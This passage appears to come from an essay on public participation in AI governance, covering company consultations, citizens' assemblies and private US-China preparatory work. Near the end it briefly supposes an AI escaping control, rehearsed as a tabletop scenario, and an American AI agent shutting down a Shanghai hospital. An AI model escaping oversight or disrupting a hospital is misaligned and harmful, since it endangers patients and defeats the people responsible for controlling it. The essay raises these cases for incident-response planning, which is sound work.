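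When AI companies consult the public, they rarely give participants a say in their biggest decisions. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Anthropic trained an experimental model on the results, and later added a principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the rules for Claude. The same year, Meta and Stanford University convened more than 1,500 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States. In 2025 OpenAI asked about 1,000 people in several countries how its models should behave, and adopted some of the changes their answers suggested. These exercises influenced products, which is more than many public consultations achieve, but they were about how a chatbot should behave and left the companies to decide whether to build the next model and how fast.

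Governments can give people more power than companies can, though they often don't. In 2024 Belgium asked 60 randomly selected people to discuss AI, but politicians could ignore their advice. Ireland went much further on abortion. An assembly of 99 citizens recommended removing the constitutional ban, parliament called a referendum, which no company could have done, and in 2018 voters removed the ban.

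Most national processes leave out foreigners, however much a country's AI laboratories affect them. A Kenyan whose hospital loses power because of an American model cannot vote for Congress. Kenya's government can vote on her behalf at the UN, but many other governments at the UN were never freely elected. Open consultations favour organisations that can pay people to read drafts, and company surveys can miss people who have never used a chatbot. Children cannot vote in national elections, and people not yet born have no say in any of these processes.

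A private convenor can include people from other countries. In 2021 a coalition of organisations used a lottery to assemble 100 people from around the world to discuss climate change, and presented their conclusions at the UN conference in Glasgow. In a group of 100 that mirrored the world's population, about 35 members would come from India and China and four from the United States. A similar assembly on pacing AI development would be a better guide to what humanity wants than a survey of ChatGPT's customers. It would still be consultation, the fourth rung on Arnstein's ladder of citizen participation, unless governments agreed in advance to act on its advice.

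### What private channels can prepare

Private groups could do much of the work the official talks have left undone. Scientists could propose a definition of an AI incident and a threshold for reporting one. Laboratories and cloud providers in both countries could rehearse on paper their response to an AI escape, using the kind of scenario Mengesha suggests, to find out who fails to notify whom. Researchers could publish the error rates of inspection methods. Citizens' assemblies could tell negotiators which risks people will accept, and in exchange for what.

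Chinese participants may need their government's permission even for some of this, and Americans may need an export licence to share certain technical details. Governments must make the final promises, because only they can admit foreign inspectors, license chip exports or punish a company that hides an incident. If an American AI agent shut down a hospital in Shanghai, OpenAI or Anthropic could explain how it happened, but Beijing would also want Washington to confirm that nobody in the US government had ordered it.
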